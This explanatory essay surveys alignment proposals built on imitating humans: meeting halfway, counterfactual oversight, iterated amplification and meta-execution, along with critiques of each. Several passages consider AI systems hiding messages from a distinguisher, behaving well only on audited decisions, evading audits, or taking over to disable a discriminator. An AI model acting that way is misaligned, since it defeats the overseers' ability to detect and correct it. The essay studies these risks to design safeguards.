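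Cohen agreed that this was true of chess, which a machine can master without a model of a person, and to a lesser extent of driving. But he thought a machine trying to take over the world would have to model how people reason strategically and what makes them suspicious, which is a large part of what an imitator has to learn. He also pointed out that an imitator needs to predict people only in situations they actually meet, whereas a planner has to predict how they would respond to plans it never carries out. They disagreed about how much detail each kind of machine can leave out, and neither had measurements to settle it.

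### Training scores for an imperfect imitator

If a machine can't copy a person exactly, its designers at least want to know when it is copying the person badly. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two kinds of training that Taylor and colleagues considered. In adversarial training, the imitator tries to fool a second system, the distinguisher. In retrodiction, the imitator produces a probability distribution over answers, and its score is the logarithm of the estimated probability it gave to the human's actual answer. Variational autoencoders work this way.

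Adversarial training makes some failures easy to see. If the humans always solve the Sudoku puzzles they receive and the imitator can't, the distinguisher only has to check whether the grid is correct. A retrodiction score is harder to interpret, because a low score might mean that the model is poor or that even an excellent model couldn't have guessed the answer. For example, two good essays on the same subject may have almost no sentences in common, so even a perfect model of the writer would give each a very small probability.

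Retrodiction handles faults that the distinguisher can't detect better than adversarial training does. If humans supply photographs of cat drawings, an imitator trained adversarially could hide messages in similar photographs without penalty. Under retrodiction, the imitator gains nothing by moving probability from the photographs people took to ones with hidden messages. The disadvantage is that even if a task is easy to imitate, there may be no efficient model that can also show how much probability it gave to a particular answer.

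Designers could also choose which aspects of the human's behavior the imitator has to match, as jessicat (2016) suggested in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* for cases where copying everything would be inefficient. One method is moment matching, which reproduces chosen averages of the behavior. For example, if a person answers questions with numbers, the imitator might learn only the mean and variance of her answers and draw its own from a bell curve with that mean and variance.

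This can produce answers that she never gives. Suppose she says 0 half the time and 100 the other half. The bell curve then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, so about two thirds of the imitator's answers will lie between 0 and 100, where she never answers.

Designers can reduce this problem by adding a second score based on the probability the predictor assigns to her exact answers. Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that a predictor gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimates. Their sum is also proper, so combining them doesn't reward false reports.

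In the blocks example, a selective measure could score only whether the pile is standing at the end. The slow robot would then match the human exactly, with the pile standing 95% of the time and collapsed 5% of the time. But the measure would ignore everything else, including what the robot knocks over on its way to the blocks.

As jessicat acknowledged, it is unclear how safe selective measures are, because a machine that does a task differently from a human may do it dangerously. One version models the human as a somewhat erratic planner, estimates the reward she seems to be pursuing, and imitates her by running such a planner on that reward. If the estimate is slightly wrong, the planner might find extreme solutions that satisfy the reward as written, which is the problem imitation was meant to avoid.

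### Having the human meet the machine halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposed that the human change how she does the task so that the machine can copy her. He thought an approval-directed design suited machines too weak to fool their users, and imitation suited machines powerful enough to copy them. A practical system might be able to manipulate its user but not imitate her, in which case neither approach would suit it.

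The scheme adds a third participant, Eva, a second AI system. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses which of them produced each output. Hugh always completes the task, but he tries to do so in a way that Eva will attribute to Arthur. Arthur's training rewards only outputs that Eva attributes to Hugh, so Arthur needs no description of the task.

They repeat this until Eva can't tell the other two apart, Hugh can't do the task while passing for Arthur, or Arthur can't pass for Hugh. In the block-stacking example, Hugh would find that Eva can identify him when he stacks quickly, so he would slow down to ten seconds, which the robot can match. The robot can no longer do well by failing, because Hugh always succeeds and Eva can see whether the pile is standing.

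Christiano called what the scheme can teach the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. The intersection can exclude tasks that both can do. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can cross a room, but the intersection can't move at all. Formally, the intersection can achieve a task X if Eva can't learn to sort every method of completing X into two sets, one containing no method that Arthur can learn and the other containing no method that Hugh can learn.

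To see why this definition matches what Arthur can learn, suppose the game has ended and Arthur still can't do X. Hugh always does X, and Christiano assumed that Eva can tell success from failure, so Eva can tell Hugh from Arthur. Eva's classifier then divides the ways of doing X into those it attributes to Hugh and those it attributes to Arthur. Neither Hugh nor Arthur has found a way of doing X that the classifier attributes to the other. This is the division in the definition, so X lies outside the intersection. The argument assumes that the learners converge and have exhausted what they are able to learn.

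The design resembles a generative adversarial network, a method that Goodfellow, Bengio and others had recently introduced. One network, the generator, produces examples such as pictures, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Arthur acts as the generator, Eva as the discriminator, and Hugh as the source of real pictures, except that real pictures are fixed, while Hugh changes what he produces to suit Arthur. Christiano thought this would help most with tasks that are much harder to do than to judge.

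### Abbeel and Ng's apprentice, and a game with stars

Christiano also found nearly the same procedure in an older paper about learning from demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Abbeel and Ng considered how to teach a machine to drive. A good driver balances speed, distance from other cars, a slight preference for the middle lane and much else. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive, they didn't think they could write down the correct weight for each of these.

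They described every situation s by a list of k features, φ(s), each a number between 0 and 1. One might record whether the car has just collided with another. They assumed that the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of these features, w*·φ(s). For any policy π, the feature expectations are

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)],

the expected total of each feature over time, with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The value of a policy is then w*·μ(π). If a learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its value is also within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are, so long as their absolute values add up to no more than 1. The learner never has to discover the weights.

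The learner finds such a policy as follows.

1. It starts with an arbitrary policy.
2. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, it stops.
4. Otherwise it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds this policy to its collection, and returns to step 2.

At the end, the learner can choose one of its policies at random for each run, with probabilities that bring its average features close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the process ends within a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also gave a formula for how many demonstrations are enough. With 10 features, a permitted error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and a 95% chance of success, it gives about 12,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, so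 a learner may need far fewer.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano's comparison on Arbital, Hugh is the expert, Eva performs step 2 and Arthur performs step 4. The weights that Abbeel and Ng called a reward can also serve as a classifier, since they give the expert a higher total than any of Arthur's policies. Christiano noted that the method is imitation even though it uses reinforcement learning. It doesn't aim to outperform the expert, and it reproduces every quirk of the demonstrations that shows up in the features.

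Abbeel and Ng assumed that reinforcement learning always finds the best policy for any weights they give it. Christiano considered what happens when it can't. He imagined a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine, Arthur, can't learn to do. Eva, which tries to tell the two apart, might learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. If Arthur already scores as many points as the human, stars are the only remaining difference, so Eva puts all the weight on them. In the next round Arthur trains to collect stars, fails, and is no longer rewarded for scoring points. A designer might recover the earlier policy, since the method keeps every policy it trains, but further training would not improve it.

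Under Christiano's proposal, the human player looks at Eva's rule, sees that collecting stars identifies her as human, and stops collecting them, while still trying to score as many points as she can. Eva then trains again, and if Eva finds another difference, the player adjusts again. If Eva's rule were a simple weighted sum, the player could read it from the weights. If Eva were a more complicated classifier, the player could play the game and watch what makes Eva guess "human".

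A harder case arises if the machine moves through the game along paths that a human player finds difficult to follow. Christiano suggested that the player steer an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X". The character's movements might then look like the machine's while the strategy remained the player's. Another option was to let an algorithm search near the player's path for one that fools Eva.

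Eva also has to train against more than Arthur's latest strategy. Otherwise Arthur could keep switching between two strategies, and Eva would always be prepared for the wrong one. Abbeel and Ng avoid this by comparing the expert with every earlier policy. Other methods give equal weight to all strategies so far and reward less predictable play. Christiano added that a sufficiently clever Eva could choose its classifier before Hugh chooses his demonstration. Hugh would then need to understand only that classifier, rather than every rule Eva could learn.

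Christiano thought researchers already did something similar without planning to. They tend to demonstrate tasks that existing systems can perform, in ways those systems can copy. Making the process explicit would show what happens as the systems become more capable and human time becomes more expensive.

### Consulting the human once in a hundred thousand decisions

Playing every round with Hugh would take a lot of his time. To avoid this, Christiano proposed counterfactual oversight, in which the machine does what it predicts a human would have told it to do, but rarely gets actual instructions from one.

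Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that flips a heavily biased coin before each decision. The coin might come up heads once in 100,000 flips. The system consults a human only after heads, but after either result it acts on a prediction of what the human would say if the coin had come up heads. At a million decisions a day, it would consult the human about ten times a day.

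Because the human answers so few questions, she can spend hours on a decision that the machine made in a fraction of a second. She can oversee many machines at once, and her real answer can arrive after the machine has acted. A committee could replace her. Christiano even mentioned a democracy, though he admitted this would involve some practical problems.

The rare consultations also give the machine something definite to predict. If it can't foresee the coin flip, it can't behave well only on the decisions that a human will review. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* compares this with ordinary machine learning, where engineers label examples, train a system on them and then release it into situations that may be unlike those examples. Under counterfactual oversight, the human's examples are a random sample of the decisions the system is making now, so the two can't differ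 noticeably. A system that usually does well on the reviewed decisions must therefore usually do well on the rest. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the scheme as a counterfactual oracle (a system trained on randomly selected episodes) applied to imitating a human.

The assurance covers typical decisions and can easily miss a single disastrous one. If a human reviews about one in 100,000 decisions, chosen at random, she will see about one in 100,000 of the machine's mistakes. The system can learn from the one she sees if such a mistake costs a few dollars, but if it starts a war, the other 99,999 matter more. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* raises the same worry, arguing that most bounds from statistical learning theory are too weak where one wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe. It proposes asking the human when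 a prediction is unreliable, rather than at random.

Christiano recognized that a machine with a weak understanding of people could predict the human wrongly and make errors that a real overseer would catch. If its understanding is good, the predicted human might even judge better than a real one, because she has had time to think. He suggested testing this by recording the circumstances of a decision and comparing how well the machine and a hurried human predict the conclusion that long deliberation would reach. Such a test would not remove the need for the machine to cooperate. A flexible system with the goal of excluding the human would have many opportunities to do so, and counterfactual oversight adds one more point at which her involvement could fail.

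When the procedure is combined with meeting halfway, Arthur chooses an action, x, and usually carries it out. Occasionally, at random or because another system suspects an error, the process stops before Arthur acts. Hugh and Eva then study the situation without seeing x. Hugh can question Eva to find out what it expects, and can use other AI assistants. He then chooses an action, x′, that does what he wants done and is likely to pass for Arthur's. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is which. If Eva is right, it gains 1 point and Arthur loses 1. If Eva is wrong, it loses 1 point and Arthur gains 1. Arthur chooses the x with the best expected score, assuming that this guessing game will take place.

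The pause lets Hugh prevent a bad action when a decision comes up for review, instead of reporting it afterwards. The great majority of actions still go ahead without review.

### How much safety the compromise keeps

Christiano argued that this was safe partly because, as in ordinary imitation, nothing in the game rewards Arthur or Eva for results in the outside world. He added that Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize an action as catastrophic, it can treat that as evidence that the action came from Arthur. Training would then discourage such actions, and the system could also reject any action that Eva attributes to Arthur. This covers only harm that Eva can recognize from the action itself, so it would not help with the hidden messages in the cat pictures.

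The human's efforts to look like the machine create another danger, because he may give up a safety precaution as readily as stars in a video game. Suppose Hugh is showing Arthur how to cut metal, and always stops to check that nobody's hand is near the blade. If Arthur can't learn to check, Eva will learn to identify Hugh by his checking. Hugh can then keep her from telling them apart only by dropping the precaution. If he refuses, Arthur fails to learn the task, which is safe. If he has forgotten why he checks, or thinks it unimportant, he will train Arthur to cut metal without checking. Meeting halfway therefore preserves the precautions Hugh insists on, but pushes him to drop the others.

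Hugh can notice this kind of pressure only if he understands what Eva responds to, and Christiano acknowledged that the proposal depends on this. He thought Hugh might learn it by trial and error from detailed feedback, or that designers might train a transparent classifier or one that explains its judgments. Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum is transparent if the features have clear meanings. A large neural network may respond to thousands of small regularities that nobody can name, and Hugh could satisfy it without knowing what he had changed. Experience with generative adversarial networks suggested that training would work only if Eva and Arthur stayed roughly equally capable, so designers couldn't just keep Eva small enough to understand.

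Cohen also worried that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world to shut Eva off. He soon qualified this, noting that in existing generative adversarial networks, the discriminator affects the generator only through training updates, and the generator does not represent the discriminator's verdict as depending on the state of the world. He thought the incentive might still arise in other designs, depending on how the discriminator worked.

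His main objection was that meeting halfway seemed to combine the worst of both worlds, or at least to do no better than imitation. Christiano had hoped for the flexibility of approval-direction and the safety of imitation, but the intersection includes only what both Hugh and Arthur can do, which rules out any ability that Hugh lacks and any method of Hugh's that Arthur can't copy.

Cohen is right about this ceiling, but whether plain imitation would do as well as meeting halfway depends on his earlier claim that a good predictor learns whatever it is capable of learning. Hugh gains nothing by changing his normal way of working if Arthur can copy it. Otherwise, plain imitation may produce the robot that always fails, while meeting halfway produces one that stacks blocks in ten seconds. Christiano expected this mismatch to be common because he thought imitating a person is often harder than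 achieving the same goal by other means. He didn't expect the problem to become radically worse as machines improved. To get beyond the intersection, he relied on giving Hugh better AI assistants and repeating the training.

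## Copying a person who has AI assistants

An AI that perfectly copies a mediocre chess player may move faster than she does, and a company could run thousands of copies at once, but none of them will find a move that is beyond her. Christiano thought this reversed the usual difficulty. Most approaches to controlling AI have to keep a system behaving as intended while it becomes more capable. A good imitator already behaves as intended, and the problem is making it more capable than the person it copies.

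His answer was to have the machine copy Hugh working with a team of AI assistants, instead of Hugh alone. The assistants would themselves be earlier copies.

### Bootstrapping, one round at a time

Suppose Hugh can spend an hour on each question. Bootstrapping then goes as follows.

1. Hugh answers questions alone, and a first machine learns to answer as he does.
2. Hugh takes on harder questions with ten copies of the first machine. He gives each copy part of the question, then works out an answer from what they report.
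3. A second machine learns to give the answers that this team gave.
4. Hugh works with ten copies of the second machine, a third machine learns from the new team, and so on.

Hugh never spends more than an hour on a question. If every copy is perfect, the first machine's answer contains an hour of his thought. The second machine's answer contains 11 hours, one from Hugh and ten from his assistants. The third contains 1 + 10 × 11, or 111 hours, and the fourth contains 1,111.

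The assistants need a broader range of skills than the task requires. A chess player might want one assistant to evaluate a position and another to list the considerations that matter, so Hugh has to demonstrate those jobs as well as the moves. In some games, the procedure turns into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with an unnecessary human in the middle. Christiano found this partly reassuring, but thought a convincing demonstration would need the human to contribute something the algorithm couldn't.

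To describe the process in symbols, let X be the current machine and Amplify(X) be Hugh working with several copies of X. Each round trains X to reproduce Amplify(X). Christiano gave the name HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", to the idealized limit, which satisfies

HCH = Amplify(HCH).

In HCH, each of Hugh's assistants is a copy of Hugh with assistants of its own, and so on without end. Nobody could build the infinite version, but a training process that Christiano calls iterated amplification might approximate a finite one. Each round has an amplification step, in which Hugh gets better assistants, and a distillation step, in which a new machine learns to do alone what Hugh and his assistants did.

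### What each round has to preserve

Pace and Bird Concept, in *Iterated Amplification*, describe the aim as using each AI to build one that is "slightly smarter and still aligned", where "aligned" means that the system is trying to help its operator. The argument works like mathematical induction. Hugh means well. If his assistants also mean well, then so does the team, and so does a machine that has learned to act as the team does. Repeating these last two steps could produce any level of ability without losing Hugh's good intentions.

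Both of the repeated steps can fail. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes a well-meaning team of assistants whose operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group proposes increasing the number of views, and another, which doesn't know what the views are for, increases the number by counting each view three times. Each group has done its assigned job, but revenue hasn't increased. A strange and compelling argument might also make a whole group of assistants behave unpredictably. As remedies, the FAQ lists combining unreliable answers into reliable ones and reducing the number of inputs that trigger such behavior. It leaves open whether amplification preserves alignment.

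A message passed down through a hundred well-meaning assistants will probably arrive distorted, so Christiano wanted to preserve more than a wish to help. He wanted assistants that were also extremely cautious about whether they were helping and that would check with the overseer when unsure, for example by asking what the YouTube views were for. He called this property corrigibility.

### The experiments of 2018

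Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried iterated amplification on five small computing problems. In each one the machine, a neural network, received a large set of facts and had to answer questions about them:

- where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items happens up to 63 times;
- the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another;
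- the sum of a function over all six-digit binary numbers that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*;
- the shortest distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links;
- which tree a point belongs to, in a collection of trees with 64 points in total.

A hand-written algorithm, not a human, played Hugh's role, dividing each question into easier ones and combining the answers. To find where item 7 lands after ten shuffles, it queries X for where item 7 lands after five. If X returns position 22, the algorithm queries X for where the item in position 22 lands after five more, and gives that as its answer. For an odd number of shuffles, it looks up the result of the one extra shuffle directly.

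Four processes ran at the same time. In the first, the algorithm answered questions with X's help, and the researchers recorded each sub-question and answer. In the second, another network learned from these records to predict what the algorithm would do. In the third, that network worked with X to answer many more questions, and in the fourth, X learned to reproduce those answers without help. Because the predicting network could imitate the algorithm, the researchers rarely had to call on the algorithm itself, which stood in for a human whose time would be expensive.

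At first X's answers were random. The algorithm could answer the simplest questions without X, so X learned those and could then help with slightly harder ones. In the network problem, for example, the algorithm has to find the first step on the route from one point to another. It gets one suggestion from X and a second either from X again or by picking a neighboring point at random. If both are real neighbors, it uses X to estimate how far each is from the destination and takes the closer one. The result is usually a little better than X's own first suggestion, so X can learn from it.

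X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification called on the algorithm between 6,000 times (for the list of definitions) and 24,000 times (for the network distances). Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more calls, but thought that learning to divide a problem would generally take less data than learning to solve it.

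X learned each task without being given correct answers or rewards from outside, because the way the algorithm divided and combined questions defined the task. This is modest evidence that a goal can pass through many rounds of copying, but it is little evidence about whether intentions can, because a rule for composing shuffles involves no intentions. The researchers could also check every answer, which is impossible on the problems that amplification is meant for. They acknowledged that the experiments provided no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real problems, which later experiments with human participants examined. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and expected later versions to use feedback from humans.

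The designers also had to choose practice questions that covered every sub-question the algorithm might generate, which was easy for these small problems. In a realistic case, the assistants would receive questions that nobody had foreseen. The copies would be least reliable on those questions because their training had not covered them, just as a cloned driver is least reliable near the kerb.

### One wrong answer in a hundred

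Even on these well-defined problems, accuracy fell somewhat at each level. X was always less accurate than the team it copied. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was at the level below, because the team needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own.

To see how this adds up, suppose a question leads to three sub-questions, each of those leads to three more, and so on for five levels. The tree then has

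1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364

questions, or nodes. If each node has a 1% chance of an error, independently of the others, the chance that all 364 are right is 0.99³⁶⁴, or about 2.6%. With a sixth level, the tree has 1,093 nodes and the chance falls to about 1 in 59,000.

This way of scoring the tree is pessimistic because the final answer may be right despite many small errors. If Hugh asks 20 assistants for risks in a building plan and one reports a risk that doesn't exist, he may still reject the plan for the right reason. But in the shuffling problem, a single wrong position usually makes every answer above it wrong.

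Redundancy helps a great deal if errors are independent. Suppose three copies answer every node and the majority decides. A node then fails only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000 if any two wrong answers count as a wrong majority. But the copies all come from the same training, so they are likely to share misunderstandings. The last two rows of the table assume that every copy gets the question wrong at one node in a thousand, and that each copy also makes independent errors at 0.9% of the other nodes, so a single copy is still wrong about 1% of the time.

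| Arrangement | Chance that all 364 nodes are right |
|---|---|
| One copy per node | 2.6% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 90% |
| Majority of five, independent errors | 99.6% |
| Majority of three, some shared errors | 64% |
| Any number of copies, same shared errors | at most 69% |

Voting can't remove the errors that the copies share, so the last figure stays below 70% however many copies vote.

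Checking can catch some shared errors, because seeing that an answer is wrong is often easier than finding the right one. The hand-written algorithm of 2018 did a little of this, returning a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent. If a checker caught 99 of every 100 errors, including shared ones, and a second try always produced the right answer, the error rate per node would fall to 0.01% and the whole tree would be right about 96% of the time, even with one copy per node. But a checker that is itself a copy of Hugh may miss exactly the mistakes Hugh would make.

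These calculations cover only honest mistakes. If a training flaw has given every copy the same unwanted aim, the copies will vote the same way and their checks will not detect it.

### How exact does the copy have to be?

In 2018 Yudkowsky challenged Christiano about imperfect copies. He accepted that an exact imitation of a person would be just as well aligned as the person. But exact imitation would be very expensive, and Christiano had indicated that he didn't need it. Yudkowsky said it was not obvious to him how fast alignment would degrade as the imitation became less exact, and that this question was very important because Christiano was willing to accept inexact copies.

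The FAQ considers a similar worry, that losing some details of Hugh's character might be tolerable after one round, but people might not trust the machine after a hundred. It responds that imitation is only the starting point for each new machine. The designers then train the machine further, rewarding it for actions the overseer approves of and punishing it if its reasoning looks subversive. They also search for situations that might tempt it to misbehave. According to the FAQ, most of the assurance comes from this additional training, and people often mistakenly think that Christiano's plan consists only of copying and amplifying.

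Christiano also believed that corrigibility would repair itself. He thought it has a simple core that a machine can learn easily, and that a somewhat corrigible machine will try to become more so, much as a cautious person looks for new ways she might be wrong. As a crude illustration, suppose each round loses 1% of whatever made Hugh safe. Without repair, about 37% is left after a hundred rounds. If each round also repairs half of the accumulated loss, the loss levels off at about 2%. Yudkowsky's question and Christiano's answer are both about the rate of repair, which nobody had measured. Christiano agreed that corrigibility might be hard to learn safely, or might not repair itself, and said that in either case he would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan.

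The additional training works only if the overseer can tell whether the machine's reasoning is subversive, even though the new machine is more capable than any single assistant from the round before. Christiano relied on the team of assistants being more capable still. Amplification should add more capability than distillation loses, so the team should be able to see through the new machine's plans. As in counterfactual oversight, the team would review only a random sample of decisions but would severely punish any subversion it found. The FAQ compares this to tax audits. If the team audits one decision in a thousand, the penalty has to be about a thousand times as large as the gain from subversion to deter a machine that weighs one against the other. The penalty won't deter a machine that expects to be out of reach by the time of the audit.

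The team also needs the machine to explain its reasoning in terms that people can follow. The FAQ calls this a major open problem, and Christiano was then concentrating on this part of the plan. The safety of the later machines therefore comes more from the approval of Hugh's team than from the machines' resemblance to him. This raises the same questions about manipulated ratings that approval-directed agents did.

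*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, examined whether a main AI system could exploit flaws in a helper system used to align it. Every design it considered carried some risk. It rated the imitation-based form of iterated amplification above ordinary behavioral cloning, but described its ratings as subjective.

Anthropic (2026) had teams of AI agents look for better ways for a weak language model to supervise a stronger one. Christiano's design is meant to avoid that situation by having each new machine learn from a team stronger than itself, so the work is relevant to what developers could do if amplification failed to keep the overseer stronger. In another 2026 project, Anthropic had agents built on its Claude Opus 4.8 model look for fixes to one alignment failure at a time, which were scored on an objective benchmark. It chose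 such tasks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgment lets their errors pass. Amplification is meant for those hard-to-supervise tasks, and neither project tests whether an overseer's intentions survive repeated rounds of copying.

### A theory of the people in the tree

Jessica Taylor, first author on MIRI's 2016 agenda, doubted that anyone could analyze the scheme properly with the theory available. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* (2017), she wrote that there was no model of agents under which something like HCH would work. She thought that even with such a model, showing that humans fit it would be quite a challenge.

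A proof that HCH works would need a theory of how limited reasoners combine their efforts. The lack of one is easy to miss because HCH sounds like an ordinary organization. The usual theory of rational choice describes an agent that has already drawn every conclusion its evidence supports, and such an agent gains nothing by consulting copies of itself. HCH is useful only because Hugh runs out of time, forgets things and fails to see what follows from what he knows. Taylor also thought the scheme was built for machines that learn from feedback, whereas a person who thinks about a philosophical problem for a month gets hardly any. She saw this mismatch as the source of much of the difficulty. Without a strong model, the argument for amplification rested on a series of plausible claims, which she thought gave researchers little to build on.

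Christiano replied that he hoped for an argument from plausible assumptions about the world, backed by very good evidence, and didn't expect a formal proof. He thought he could make the argument without a full theory of limited reasoners.

Another commenter asked how he could be confident in a reasoning process built from learned imitations that nobody understands. Even a great deal of data showing that it reaches the same conclusions as a group of people deliberating in ideal conditions wouldn't rule out rare cases in which the two differ. Christiano answered that the machine only has to be competent and leave people in control while they do their own deliberating. He compared it to a toaster built by a less capable engineer. If he had watched the engineer build it and it made toast, he would use it without a theory of how engineers think. The commenter pointed out that a toaster needn't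 influence anyone's reasoning. The comparison is also weak because anyone can check whether a toaster works, while people would turn to HCH for answers they can't check.

### Whether a copy can go on learning

A 2025 forum discussion raised a different objection to building on copies. Cole Wyeth had proposed a method related to bootstrapping, called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. In his scheme, a person takes advice from a slightly smarter machine, under rules meant to guarantee that she can expect no harm from consulting it, judged by her own values. An imitator then learns to act as the advised person does, and the process repeats. Wyeth relied on the claim that pure imitation is probably safe.

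Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the plan would fail at the first copying step. He argued that imitation might capture what a person can do today, but not how she works things out over weeks and months. Language models trained to imitate human text know a great deal, but their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the models are in use. A person's brain keeps changing as she works, so Byrnes expected a fixed copy to be far less capable than she is. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too.

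Byrnes proposed a test to make the disagreement concrete, using AlphaZero, a program that improves at chess by playing against itself. Engineers would train it to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and record its play at every stage from beginner upwards. Another network would learn from these records how AlphaZero improves. Byrnes was sure that this network couldn't continue the improvement to 3500 with its weights frozen and without playing against itself. Wyeth at first agreed, but then said that a future imitation learner could do it if it also had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would. Another participant sketched how a language model could search through positions in writing and improve its own estimates. His version also updated the model's weights along the way, which Byrnes regarded as a different learning method rather than imitation.

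Developers could add such a method, but Byrnes argued that this would undo the safety argument, which applies only if the machine learns by imitation alone. If a machine learns to play Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts, and then keeps improving by reinforcement learning on the score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

Wyeth had in mind a machine that copies human learning. Developers would start with a broad family of learning methods and use records of a person's behavior to find the one that matches how she learns. Byrnes asked why anyone would then need repeated rounds of advice, since a million fast copies of a good researcher could just get to work. Wyeth answered that nobody knows how to copy a person faithfully through a thousand years of thought, that plain copies would be less capable than other kinds of AI, and that people would eventually want something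 beyond human level. In a follow-up, *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), he conceded that pure imitation would probably reduce performance by more than a constant factor, and that a copy would tend to drift from the original unless it kept studying her. Running a copy safely for a long time would require a good theory of how continual learning carries over to new situations.

Wyeth's answer avoids the Pac-Man problem if the match is accurate. But developers would have to establish that accuracy over years of learning, in subjects the person has never studied, and they would have no record of her learning to compare with the machine's.

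Byrnes developed his side in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). In discussing it, he imagined giving several textbooks on linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, to a language model that had never seen any. He predicted that it couldn't solve hard problems that the books don't answer. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and each time it passes the whole text through the same fixed series of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first, and Byrnes thought there were too few layers to build up all the necessary ideas in one pass. He thought that notes the model wrote to itself would only add to the text it had to process. A human student would need weeks to learn the subject, but her brain would change along the way, and sentences that were once gibberish would make sense to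 her.

A critic argued that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, so that on a later pass it could pick up an idea quickly and build on it. He also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. Another commenter pointed to a February 2026 method from Sakana AI, in which one network turns a document directly into changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes didn't count this as real continual learning. Because nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, he relied on indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on training data.

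Iterated amplification is less exposed to this objection than a single frozen copy, because each round changes the weights. If Hugh's team learns some linear algebra, the next machine can learn it in training. The training target is still the team's behavior, so this doesn't introduce a separate score, as the Pac-Man example does. But the team has to make the discovery before the next machine can learn it, and the assistants' weights are frozen while the team works. Hugh can keep learning during that time, but only at human speed. If understanding a new subject takes weeks of change in one mind, ten assistants who each think about it for an hour may never produce the first useful answer.

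## Meta-execution, a decision built from many small judgments

In meta-execution, which Christiano proposed in 2016, many copies of one agent work on a decision together, and no copy has to see more than a few lines of the problem. In iterated amplification, by contrast, Hugh reads the whole question before he divides it among his assistants.

The agent, A, can be a person or a machine trained to act like one. Christiano assumed that A is competent and pursues acceptable values. He wanted to combine copies of A into a larger system, Meta(A), that would share A's values but be more capable and harder to trick into misbehaving.

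### Messages, pointers and four operations

The system stores everything as messages, which are pieces of text that can contain pointers to other messages or to agents. A copy that sees a message can read its text, but has to follow a pointer to see what it leads to. A tree of short messages can therefore represent something as long as a book.

The first message contains the question "What should an agent in state RED do after receiving input BLUE?", where the words in capitals are pointers. RED leads to what the agent remembers, and BLUE to what it has just received. The system gives this message to a copy of A, which can do four things:

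- look at a part of the tree that it can't see yet;
- spawn a new agent and get a pointer to it;
- send an agent a message and see the reply;
- write a reply and stop.

A reply goes to the copy that asked the question. The first copy's reply determines what the whole system does.

Suppose the copies have to find the smallest of 7, 3, 9 and 4, and each may see only one pair of numbers. The pointer LIST leads to a message that contains only two more pointers, LEFT and RIGHT. LEFT leads to "7 and 3", and RIGHT leads to "9 and 4". The first copy starts with the question "What is the smallest number in LIST?"

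| Step | Copy | Operation | What the copy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Looks at LIST | It contains LEFT and RIGHT |
| 2 | First | Spawns the second copy | A pointer to that copy |
| 3 | First | Asks the second copy for the smallest number in LEFT | The reply, after step 5 |
| 4 | Second | Looks at LEFT | 7 and 3 |
| 5 | Second | Replies "3" and stops | |
| 6 | First | Spawns the third copy | A pointer to that copy |
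| 7 | First | Asks the third copy for the smallest number in RIGHT | The reply, after step 9 |
| 8 | Third | Looks at RIGHT | 9 and 4 |
| 9 | Third | Replies "4" and stops | |
| 10 | First | Compares 3 with 4, replies "3" and stops | |

The three copies use ten operations: three looks, two spawns, two messages and three replies. The second copy never learns that there is a 9, and the first never sees the 7 or the 9. A list of 1,024 numbers, nested in pairs the same way, would take 1,023 copies and 4,090 operations.

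Christiano also gave each copy a budget, and the copy uses one unit whenever it looks at something or sends a message. The example therefore uses five units. A copy that sends a message must also give the recipient part of its budget, and the recipient can return what it doesn't use. With only four units, the first copy could still send its second question but would have no budget left to give, so the third copy couldn't look at 9 and 4. A copy with no budget left must reply at once, though it can reply with a request for more.

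The system then has to turn a message into an action. It asks what text the agent should output, then what state the agent should end up in. The new state is a message, so the system can store it unchanged. To extract the text, the system asks for the first character, then for the text without that character, and repeats this until nothing remains. It can identify a character by its numerical code, which it finds by asking whether the number is zero and whether it is odd.

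For example, the digit 3 has the code 51. The system can identify this code by asking whether the number is odd, halving it and rounding down, and repeating until it reaches zero. The answers are odd, odd, even, even, odd and odd, a sequence that only 51 produces. Every question has a yes or no answer, and the system asks again if it gets any other reply.

### Why stored data never changes

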